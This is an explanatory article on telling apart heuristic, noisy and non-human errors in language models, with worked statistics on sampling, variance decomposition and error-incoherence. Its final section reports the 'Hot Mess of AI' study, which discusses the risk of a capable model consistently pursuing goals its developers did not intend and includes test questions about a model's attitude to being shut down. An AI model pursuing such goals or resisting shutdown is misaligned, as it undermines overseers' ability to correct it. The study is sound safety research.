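# Telling heuristics, noise and non-human processing apart in language model errors

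## Three explanations for a model's wrong answer

Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, generate text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Researchers explain their wrong answers in three main ways. The model may apply a shortcut that works for most questions but fails for some. Its answers may vary at random, so that a wrong one is partly due to chance. Or the model may process the question differently from people, and fail where a person would have no trouble.

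*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) includes a puzzle that illustrates the difference. A colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills its cave in 60 days. How long does it take to fill half the cave? The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59, because the cave goes from half full to full on the last day. Suppose an investigator asks each of three models this question ten times, and each model answers correctly three times.

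| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Mean of the ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59 (three times) | 30 (seven times) | 38.7 |
| B | 59 (three times) | 30, 45, 58, 60, 61, 69, 90 | 59 |
| C | 59 (three times) | 10 (seven times) | 24.7 |

All three models score 30%. Model A seems to halve the number in the question, as many people do. Model B's answers are scattered. Model C's answers are as stable as Model A's, but hardly any person would answer 10. Hagendorff and his co-authors sorted real answers in a similar way, as correct, intuitive (the tempting error) or atypical (any other error). People gave the correct answer to 38% of such puzzles, the tempting one to 55%, and some other answer to about 7%. GPT-3-babbage, a small early model, did answer "About 10 days" to one.

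Some current models no longer give the tempting wrong answer to these puzzles. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no tempting errors on two short tests of this kind, even when the prompt gave it an unreflective persona. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro still made some under the same kind of prompt. On the newer test, 41% of people's answers were tempting errors and 23% were other errors.

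### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In the simplest version, which *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) calls greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token. More often it picks at random, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours more probable tokens.

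A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, even if its probability is 0.34 and the next token's is 0.33. Identical answers at temperature zero are therefore weak evidence that a model has a firm tendency.

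Each new token depends on all the text so far, including what the model has written. A model can therefore write out intermediate steps and build on them, which is called chain of thought. Hagendorff and colleagues compare it to a person working through a sum on a notepad. Developers now train many models, often called reasoning models, to write long chains of thought before they answer.

### Bounded rationality and heuristics

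Economists traditionally modelled people as perfectly rational agents who know their options, foresee the consequences and choose the best. Herbert Simon objected in the 1950s that no real person has the information or computing power for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives his example of chess, where an exact solution would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Bounded rationality is reasoning that falls short of the ideal because time, memory or computation is limited. Simon's model of it was satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. For example, someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5 may take the second, which pays between $5.50 and $9.75, without looking at the other five.

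*Judgment under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) focuses on the errors caused by mental shortcuts, which it calls heuristics. For example, people judge distance partly by sharpness, since nearer objects usually look sharper. The rule mostly works, but it makes people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on a clear day. Anyone who knows the heuristic can predict when it will fail and in which direction.

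In one of their experiments, participants read short personality sketches of people from a group of engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. The experimenters told some participants that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. By the rules of probability, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been about 5.4 times as high in the first condition, or (0.7/0.3)². The two sets of participants gave essentially the same answers. Without a sketch, participants used the proportions correctly. So they understood the proportions but stopped using them once they could judge by resemblance. A heuristic in this sense uses only part of the relevant information, so it fails in predictable cases.

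"Bounded rationality" can become an empty label, because almost any error is compatible with some limit or other. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, tried to make the idea precise enough to test. In their account, the best heuristic for a given mind is the one that maximises

E[u(result)] − E[cost],

where the first term is the expected value of the result and the second is the expected cost of the time and mental resources that the heuristic uses. The analyst states the problem and its ideal solution, specifies which operations the mind has and what they cost, derives the best trade-off, compares its predictions with behaviour, and then revises the assumptions.

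Suppose a careful method gives the right answer 95% of the time and a shortcut gives it 80% of the time, and we deduct 4 points for the careful method's computation and 1 point for the shortcut's. If a right answer is worth 10 points, the careful method nets 5.5 on average and the shortcut nets 7, so the shortcut is the rational choice despite its extra errors. If a right answer is worth 100 points, the careful method is the better choice because it nets 91 and the shortcut nets 79. The theory therefore predicts fewer errors when accuracy matters more or when the deduction for computation is smaller.

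The number of tokens a language model writes is a natural measure of how much computation it uses. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a training method that rewards a chain of thought for making the correct answer more probable and subtracts a penalty for each token. Models trained this way wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones.

### Noise

Noise is variation between answers that should be the same. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists random sampling of tokens among its causes. It distinguishes random error from systematic error, which has a consistent direction. Systematic error, or bias, remains after an investigator averages a model's answers over many runs and wordings. In the bat example, Model B has no bias because its ten answers average exactly 59, while Model A's average is about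 20 days too low.

Sampling is only one source of noise. A model may answer 59 to one wording of the puzzle and 30 to an equivalent wording, or change its choice when the options appear in a different order. Setting the temperature to zero removes the sampling noise but not this variation.

### Processing that people do not share

Some errors are stable but don't resemble human shortcuts. For example, models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) attribute this to tokenization, because a model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry" and have no direct access to the letters. They compare the failure to a limit of perception and warn against concluding that the model cannot count.

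A second case comes from how developers train models. GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, attribute the gap to the fact that 30 appears more often in ordinary text, which matters to a system whose basic training is to predict text. A person who counts one letter at a time has no reason to do worse at 29, though someone who estimates might also round to 30. Processing is qualitatively different from a person's when it depends on features people do not use. An odd answer is a hint of this, but it is stronger evidence if accuracy varies with a feature that would make no difference to a person.

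### What each explanation predicts

| | Heuristic | Noise | Qualitatively different processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs | Low | High | Low |
| Wrong answers | The tempting ones that people also give | Scattered, with no clear favourite | Ones that people rarely give |
| Changes to the question that matter | Adding or removing the cue that sets off the shortcut | Trivial changes, with no consistent direction | Features people ignore, such as how common the answer is in text |
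| Effect of averaging many runs | Error remains | Error shrinks | Error remains |
| Effect of longer reasoning | Error should shrink if computation was the limit | Uncertain: extra steps can catch slips or add new ones | Helps only if the written steps avoid the problem, for example by spelling a word out letter by letter |

These predictions are for pure cases, and real cases are less clear-cut. For instance, noise can push answers in one direction when the scale has a maximum or minimum.

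Repeating the question separates Model B from the other two. It does little to separate A from C, and for that an investigator has to look at the wrong answers themselves and at what changes them. Even "30 days" is ambiguous. It could come from halving 60, or from a pull toward numbers that are common in text. Changing the total to 58 days helps, because halving now gives 29, a less common number, while a pull toward common numbers would still favour something like 30. (The correct answer becomes 57.)

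Results from a larger early model, GPT-3-davinci-003, fit the heuristic column well. It gave the tempting answer to 80% of the puzzles. In a preprint of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) removed the words "doubles" or "triples" from puzzles like the one about the bats, and the model answered 98% of them correctly. Simple division is the right method without those words, so a model that divides regardless of what the question asks would be expected to do well.

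The evidence on longer reasoning is more mixed. When the researchers told the same model to use algebra, tempting answers fell from 80% to 29%, but correct answers rose only from 5% to 28%, and atypical errors rose from 15% to 43%. The written steps made the model less likely to take the shortcut, but often led to other errors. Newer models gain more from written reasoning. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tested whether models could work out which two of several variables determined an outcome. When DeepSeek V3 had to answer directly, its accuracy fell quickly toward chance or zero as the number of variables grew. With written reasoning, it lost accuracy mainly on the hardest logical rules. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 stayed nearly perfect throughout.

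Reasoning can also leave a wrong first answer unchanged. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, had two Qwen models answer questions directly and then again with a full chain of thought. Depending on the model and the test, the second attempt repeated between 26% and 62% of the initial wrong answers. The highest figures were for MuSR, a set of story problems with only a few options each, so a model can more easily pick the same wrong option twice by chance.

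### Mixtures, and what accuracy hides

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model. Even Model A is partly noisy, since it sometimes answers 59. Ku and her co-authors report that when models chose between gambles without a chain of thought, their choices were noisy and also sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether, as a heuristic might. The practical task is to estimate how much each explanation contributes to a model's errors on a given kind of question.

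A model's score cannot show which explanation is correct, as the three imaginary models illustrate, and correct answers can mislead too. GPT-3-babbage solved 15% of the puzzles, but nearly all of its successes were on a type where repeating the most common number in the question happens to give the right answer. Lieder and Griffiths point out that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. More kinds of evidence rule out some of these mechanisms, but never leave only one.

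### Why the difference matters

The most common remedy for an unreliable model is to run it many times and take the most frequent answer. Shen and Yao show when this works. Let p be the share of runs that give the correct answer, and κ the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong one. The correct answer's lead in the vote is

Δ = p − κ(1 − p).

Models A and C each repeat a single wrong answer, so κ is 1 and Δ is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. For Model B, κ is 1/7 and Δ is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. With enough runs, Model B's vote will almost certainly settle on 59, even though most of its individual answers are wrong. The votes for Models A and C will almost certainly settle on 30 and 10, respectively.

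Real models often resemble A and C in this respect. Shen and Yao found that on questions where a vote over 20 runs failed, the wrong answers clustered on one option, and on many of these questions every wrong answer was the same. Some clustering is expected, because a vote fails only when many runs give the same wrong answer, but complete agreement goes well beyond that. More runs of the same model cannot change the sign of Δ, but adding different models can if they do not share the error.

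Systematic errors also differ in how easily people can foresee them. Testers can draw on decades of research on human judgment to find questions with a tempting wrong answer, so errors like Model A's are relatively easy to look for. They may be harder to notice in use, since a human checker may find "30 days" just as convincing. Testers have no comparable research to help them predict errors from unfamiliar processing. A tester who tried GPT-4 only on lists of 30 letters would have judged it a reliable counter, and would have had no particular reason to try 29.

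## Choosing the questions and repeating them

Before collecting any answers, an investigator has to decide what will count as a wrong one. The simplest standard is a known correct answer. In *Reliability Under Randomness*, Grover (2025) gave three open models 240 arithmetic problems such as (45 − 12) × 3 + 7, which equals 106, once at temperature zero and four times at each of three higher temperatures. One of the models, Mixtral-8x7B, scored about 30% at every temperature, but it could have missed different problems on each run and still got the same score. An investigator therefore needs to keep the answers to each question as well as the totals.

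When nobody knows the truth, the investigator can check whether a model's answers are coherent, meaning consistent with each other. If a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of no rain at 50%, at least one answer is wrong, even if we can't tell which. This check misses errors that are consistent with each other. A model that answers 80% and 20% is coherent but may still be a bad forecaster.

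The third standard is what people answer, which an investigator needs to call an error human-like. The choice of people and measure matters. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on, for example, how well the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes. They compared the ratings with trained experts' scores and with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils had learned that year. Models that agreed more with the experts did not agree more with the learning gains, and often agreed less. Both standards are imperfect, because the experts watched videos while the models only read transcripts, and the estimates of learning are noisy. Still, the same rating could be right by one standard and wrong by the other.

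### Avoiding puzzles the model has seen

Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, tested an earlier generation of models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 2, on the standard Wason selection task. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and the task is to turn over only the cards needed to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct answer is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4.

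Textbooks and websites have explained this puzzle for decades. A model that answers "A and 7" may have worked it out, or it may be repeating a solution from its training text. A wrong answer is ambiguous too, since the same texts describe the usual mistake and the model may be repeating that.

The usual remedy is to write new questions or change the details of old ones. The bat puzzle, for instance, reworks a famous puzzle about lily pads that cover a lake. The new numbers should make halving and the correct method give different answers. If the bats fill the cave in 2 days, both give 1. Models can also do better when the answer is a common number, as GPT-4 did when counting 30 letters, so it is safer to use several versions whose answers include both common and rare numbers.

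If a model does much better on the famous version of a question than on altered versions that are no harder, it has probably memorised part of the answer. Testing the versions on people is one way to compare their difficulty. A model can still use a remembered method, such as "subtract one when something doubles", after the numbers change, so material that was never public is a stronger safeguard. Hardy and Kim chose lesson transcripts partly because privacy laws keep nearly all of them off the internet.

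The questions must also suit the explanation under test. A test for a human fallacy needs newly generated problems on which the fallacy predicts a particular wrong answer. A test for limited computation can use games in which each move shows how far ahead the player reasoned.

### Deciding what to vary

An investigator can repeat a question exactly, reword it, reorder its options or relabel them. These choices determine what counts as noise. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If the wrong answer always comes first, the model is wrong every time and seems strongly biased toward that answer. If the investigator shuffles the options, the model's answers split evenly and look like noise. The investigator needs a record of the order in each run to see that the model consistently prefers the first option. Changing the labels from A and B to 1 and 2, without changing the order, tests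 whether the model prefers the letter A or the first position.

The changes should not affect the correct answer or how hard it is to give. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows how much one mistake can matter. Messing tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with several versions of the instructions. One version left out the request to answer with a letter, and as a result many responses ran too long and the program cut them off. Without that version, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated accuracy. Including it and marking the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the figure to 70%.

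Models also remain sensitive to harmless changes in a question. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added typos, extra spaces, paraphrases and other changes to eight standard tests, and checked that nearly all the altered questions kept the information needed to answer them. These changes accounted for roughly half of the variance in correctness for most open models, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These figures are upper limits, because the researchers ran each version only once and could not separate the effects of the changes from variation between runs.

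### What temperature zero hides

At temperature zero, sensitivity to wording can look like a firm tendency. Suppose one wording of the bat puzzle makes "30" slightly more probable than "59", and an equivalent wording does the reverse. A hundred runs of the first wording would all produce 30, but a hundred different wordings might produce about fifty of each answer.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes how temperature moves variation from one place to another. If we score each answer as 1 or 0, then

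total variance = variance between questions + average variance between runs of a question.

Wang calls the first part data noise and the second part prediction noise. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in the easier half and a 10% chance for each question in the harder half. The variance between runs is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, the variance between questions is 0.4² = 0.16, and the total is 0.25. Now suppose that at temperature zero the model always gets the easier half right and the harder half wrong. The variance between runs falls to 0, but the variance between questions rises to 0.5² = 0.25, so the total is still 0.25.

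Wang found a similar shift when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. When the temperature was lowered from 0.8 to 0.2, the main source of noise changed from differences between runs to differences between questions, while the total noise stayed about the same. Some weaknesses that look fixed on certain questions at a low temperature may therefore be uncertainty that a higher temperature would reveal.

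### Why answers can still vary at temperature zero

Models that run on a company's servers often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, which in theory makes the answer always the same. Part of the reason is that computers round intermediate results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

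Rounding causes variation only if the order of the calculations changes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, for why it does. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change how the software divides up its sums. A model's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using it. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly equally probable tokens ranks higher, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

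The company also wrote software that does the calculations the same way regardless of the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), this produced identical output in 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B, but cut the number of tokens the system could process per second by about 61.5%. A later version reduced the loss to about 34%. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines another cause of variation, caching, in which a server reuses earlier computations for the start of a prompt. It also cites a study in which changing only the software that ran the model moved test scores by up to 16.6 points. Investigators who use a hosted model should repeat questions even at temperature zero, and record the model version and date.

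### Random typos that push answers one way

Noise in a question can scatter the answers unevenly. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models that judge whether a text shows social bias. In one item, two employees work a double shift, one of them is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. The judging model reads a response and decides whether it picks the first person, the second person or neither. The researchers added typos to a little over a quarter of the words in each response and asked the model to judge it again.

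| Judge | Decisions that changed | From neither to a person | From a person to neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |

(The first column also includes switches from one person to the other.)

The three open models always chose the most probable token, so the typos, not random sampling, changed their decisions. Llama judged that about 45% of the 3,822 responses picked someone before the typos were added, and about 51% afterwards. Anyone using Llama to compare edited articles with hastily typed posts would find more social bias in the posts, even if the content were the same.

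Averaging over different typos would not solve this. The researchers tried a mixture of typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation with four random seeds. Llama switched from "neither" to a person between 253 and 288 times, and from a person to "neither" at most four times. The researchers' explanation is that a judge needs the whole text to conclude that it favours nobody, but can pick a person based on one surviving fragment. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

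The study compared each judge's decisions with its own decisions on the clean text, so the results show that decisions changed, but not whether the original ones were correct. The items also came from only 42 basic questions. This matters less for Llama, which showed the imbalance on 41 of them with the mixed noise and a tie on the other. For GPT-5.4, the difference between 30 and 24 could easily be chance.

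### Working out what to repeat

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests marked by human raters, is a way to estimate how much each source, such as the question or its wording, contributes to the variation in scores. An investigator asks every question in every wording, preferably several times, and fits a statistical model that estimates the variance from each source. The model also estimates interactions, such as a wording that makes some questions harder and others easier.

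Hardy and Kim applied this to the squared difference between each model's rating and the learning gains. The choice of model accounted for about 7% of the variance in this error, the prompt for 2%, the aspect of teaching for 8% and the transcript for 2%. Interactions accounted for more, including 19% from particular models misjudging particular aspects of particular transcripts. Switching to a different model or prompt would therefore not reliably fix the problem. However, the study used only three prompts, so the estimate for prompts is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%. Another 24% of the variance combines the most complex interaction with any noise between runs. Hardy and Kim ran each combination only once, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that such a design cannot measure noise between runs.

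These figures also show how many models and prompts it takes to identify the error that all of them share on a given aspect and transcript. The shared part is 4% of the variance. The other parts that vary between models or prompts for the same aspect and transcript are 19% (models), 2% (prompts) and 24% (the remainder), and averaging shrinks each of them. With m models and p prompts, the reliability of the average is approximately

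0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19/m + 0.02/p + 0.24/(mp)).

One model with one prompt gives 0.08, so a single error shows almost nothing about what models have in common. Using three prompts raises this only to 0.13, while using 16 models with one prompt raises it to 0.46. The full study, with 16 models and three prompts, gives 0.63, close to the 0.66 that Hardy and Kim calculated from their unrounded estimates.

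An investigator who is diagnosing just one model has to divide the budget between wordings and runs. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, provides simulated data in which models mark short pieces of writing from 0 to 5. For one model, the variance from wordings that change the relative marks is 0.124, and the variance between runs is 0.108. With w wordings and r runs of each, the error variance is

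0.124/w + 0.108/(wr).

| Design | Answers per piece | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 run | 1 | 0.48 |
| 1 wording, 5 runs | 5 | 0.38 |
| 5 wordings, 1 run each | 5 | 0.22 |
| 5 wordings, 5 runs each | 25 | 0.17 |

Using five wordings reduces error much more than running the same wording five times. No number of extra runs could bring the error for a single wording below 0.35 points. In the simulation, agreement between runs was above 0.9, where 1 is perfect, so an investigator who checked only that would have thought the marks highly reliable.

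The best design depends on the task. In Messing's MMLU data, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so adding questions helped most. Asking every question three times gave accuracy estimates with 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a design based on a small pilot study. He recommends running such a pilot first, but his aim was to estimate overall accuracy. Finding out why a model misses a particular question still requires repeated answers to that question.

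### How many runs are enough

Suppose a model answers "30 days" in 7 out of 10 runs of the bat puzzle. How sure can we be that this is its usual answer? Wang uses the standard bell-curve approximation for samples of more than about 100. For smaller ones, a better choice is the Wilson interval, which for a proportion p in n runs is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 7 out of 10, the interval runs from 40% to 89%, so the model might well give this answer less than half the time. For 21 out of 30, which is the same proportion, it runs from 52% to 83%. Thirty runs are therefore enough to conclude that "30 days" is probably the model's usual answer to this wording, while ten are not.

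A weaker preference is harder to detect. If a model answers 30 with a probability of 60% and 59 otherwise, then 30 won't be the majority answer in about 37% of ten-run tests and 18% of thirty-run tests. Rare answers are also easy to miss. If an answer never appears in 10 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 26%, or almost 10% if it never appears in 30.

These calculations assume independent runs, so they don't apply to a model that repeats itself at temperature zero. Their results also apply only to the wording the investigator used. Running ten wordings three times each takes the same number of runs as running one wording thirty times, and can also show whether the usual answer depends on the wording.

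## Splitting errors into a consistent part and a variable part

With repeated answers to a question, an investigator can measure how much of a model's error is consistent and how much varies. For a numerical question, the rule is

average squared error = (mean answer − correct answer)² + variance.

The first term on the right is the squared bias. In the bat puzzle, Model A's mean answer is 20.3 days too low, so the squared bias is 412. The variance is 177, which is 30% of the total error of 589. Model B has no bias, so variance makes up all of its error.

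*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) defines error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the model always gives the same answer, to 1, when its errors cancel out on average. It does not measure whether a model's answers to related questions are coherent.

### Multiple-choice answers

Options A to D have no numerical distance between them, so the calculation usually represents an answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. If the first of four options is correct, the correct answer is y = (1, 0, 0, 0), and a run that picks the third option gives f = (0, 0, 1, 0). The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, so it is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one.

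Let m be the average of f over all runs. Its entries are the shares of runs that picked each option. Since y − f = (y − m) + (m − f), squaring gives

|y − f|² = |y − m|² + |m − f|² + 2(y − m)·(m − f).

The last term averages to zero over the runs, because f averages to m. What remains is

average error = |y − m|² + average of |m − f|² = bias² + variance.

The variance also has a simpler form, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares.

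Suppose two models each answer a four-option question correctly in 40% of runs. Model D gives the same wrong answer in the other 60%, while Model E gives each of the three wrong answers in 20% of runs.

| | Share of runs for each option (correct one first) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 0.4, 0.6, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| Model E | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |

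For Model D, the squared bias is (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6² = 0.72, and the variance is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. The measure ranks the two models in the order we would hope for. For a whole test, an investigator divides the summed variance of all the questions by the total error.

### Two ways to misread the number

A model that guesses at random scores 0.5 rather than 1, even though it is as noisy as a model can be. With four options, its error is 1.5, and bias and variance contribute 0.75 each. Its average answer gives every option 25%, which is far from the correct answer, and that distance counts as bias even though the model prefers no option. It scores 0.5 for any number of options. Model E, which is right more often than a random guesser, scores higher.

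Error-incoherence also depends on accuracy. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question in a share e of runs and the right answer in the rest. Its error is 2e and its variance is 2e(1 − e), so its error-incoherence is 1 − e. If training reduces the mistake from 60% of runs to 10%, error-incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.9, even though the wrong answer hasn't changed.

A more general formula separates the two influences. Let s be the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same. Then

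error-incoherence = 1 − e(1 + s)/2.

With four options, s ranges from 1/3 (wrong answers evenly spread) to 1 (wrong answers all the same). Error-incoherence is therefore between 0.90 and 0.93 for a model that is wrong in 10% of runs, and between 0.1 and 0.4 for one that is wrong in 90% of runs, however the wrong answers are distributed. An investigator who wants to know whether wrong answers cluster should report e and s separately, because error-incoherence mostly reflects e.

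### The version for probabilities

Some models state a probability for each option instead of picking one. A common measure of error is then −log f(correct), where f(correct) is the probability the model gave to the correct option. This also splits into two parts:

average of −log f(correct) = −log g(correct) + average of KL(g, f).

Here g is a central prediction. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(g, f), measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and equals the sum of g × log(g/f) over the options. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) gives a short proof that covers both this version and the squared one.

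The central prediction here is a geometric mean, which multiplies probabilities where an ordinary average adds them (Heskes, 2025, *Bias-variance decompositions*). Suppose a model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.9 on one run and 0.5 on another. The ordinary average is 0.7, but the geometric mean, after rescaling so that the two options sum to one, is 0.75. The bias is −log 0.75 = 0.29, the variance is 0.11, and error-incoherence is 0.28. The Brier version gives an error-incoherence of 0.31 for the same answers.

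The two versions can differ much more when a model simply picks a letter. Every other option then has a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is infinite. Hägele and colleagues avoid this by adding 10⁻¹² to each probability and rescaling. Applying their method to the imaginary models gives these results:

| | Error-incoherence, Brier | Error-incoherence, KL |
|---|---|---|
| Model D | 0.40 | 0.67 |
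| Model E | 0.60 | Over 0.99 |
| Random guesser | 0.50 | 0.93 |

With single-letter answers, the geometric mean puts nearly all its weight on the model's most common answer. Model E is wrong 60% of the time, but its most common answer is correct, so almost all of its error counts as variance. A figure of 0.67 therefore means different things in the two versions, and comparisons between studies need to use the same version.

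Another version, for plain right-or-wrong scoring, sets bias to 1 if the most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Model D has a bias of 1, and variation reduces its error from 1 to 0.6 because its other answers are all correct. Variance adds to the error on some questions and subtracts from it on others, so Hägele and colleagues did not compute error-incoherence this way.

### Correcting for a small number of runs

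With only a few runs, the observed answers lie closer to their own average than to the average the model would give over many runs. This makes the variance look smaller than it is and the bias look larger. With a single run, the variance is always zero and any error looks like pure bias.

For the Brier version, the correction is simple if the runs are independent. With n runs, multiply the observed variance by n/(n − 1), and subtract the observed variance divided by n − 1 from the squared bias. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same correction for a related problem, comparing a model's confidence with its accuracy p over k runs, where the amount to subtract is p(1 − p)/(k − 1). (A similar subtraction is needed when checking whether related probability judgments agree.)

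If Model D's figures came from ten runs, the corrected variance would be 0.53 and its error-incoherence 0.44 instead of 0.40. With thirty runs, the corrected error-incoherence would be 0.41. The correction removes the bias in each part on average, but estimates from ten runs are still imprecise.

The split also misses any variation that the investigator didn't sample. Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022) prove in *Ensembling over Classifiers* that holding one source of randomness fixed overstates the bias and understates the variance by the same amount. If one wording of the bat puzzle always produces 59 and another always produces 30, analysing them separately shows no variance, while pooling them gives an error-incoherence of 0.5.

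### The Hot Mess study

Hägele and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, used error-incoherence to study how AI systems might fail as they become more capable. One worry in AI safety is that a very capable system will consistently pursue a goal its developers did not intend. The researchers wanted to know whether failures look like that or more like a "hot mess" of actions that serve no particular goal. They treated bias as a sign of the first kind of failure and variance as a sign of the second.

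They ran the experiments in the summer of 2025 with leading reasoning models of the time, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and with several sizes of the open model Qwen3. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the exact levels may no longer apply. The tests were:

- GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, both multiple-choice. The researchers put ten different random sets of example questions before each question and ran each version three times.
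- SWE-bench, in which a model works as an agent to fix problems in real software. Automatic tests check the result.
- Questions about a model's attitudes, for example to being shut down, in which one answer counts as the safe one.

The researchers ran each question or task at least 30 times. The leading models gave probabilities for the options on GPQA and MMLU. The main results use the KL version, and the Brier version gave similar trends.

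In a check with 100 runs per question from o3-mini on GPQA, the averages over all questions settled after around 30 runs. The figures for individual questions may keep changing after that, since more runs can turn up rare answers. The 30 runs on GPQA and MMLU are not fully independent, because groups of three share the same examples. In the Brier version, this design would understate the variance by about 3% if all the variation came from sampling, and by 10% if it all came from the examples.

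The most consistent finding was that error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer. To test this, the researchers divided questions into equal groups by how much a model wrote on average before answering. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence was higher for tasks on which the model took more actions. The size of the increase varied between models. On SWE-bench, o3-mini started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini started higher and rose less. On GPQA, the different sizes of Qwen3 had almost the same levels and slopes, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

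Harder questions tend to get longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs of the same question. They split each question's runs at the median length and calculated error-incoherence for each half. On both GPQA and SWE-bench, the longer runs had much higher error-incoherence but similar average accuracy.

The effect of model size on error-incoherence varied with question difficulty and model family. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their error-incoherence was lower on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in the Gemma 3 family, but not in the Llama 3 family.

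The researchers also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models ended up closer to the target, but bias fell faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. Because these models always picked the most probable token, the variance came from different starting points rather than from disagreement between repeated answers.

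Finally, the researchers varied the reasoning budget, which sets how much a model may or should reason. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long runs.

### Which findings could be arithmetic?

The increase in error-incoherence with model size on hard questions is the easiest result to explain without any change in how models fail. If a model keeps making the same mistake but makes it in 50% of runs instead of 80%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in the Brier version. Larger models were more accurate on these questions, so we should expect some increase. Showing that anything else had changed would require comparing models at equal accuracy or looking at how the wrong answers cluster.

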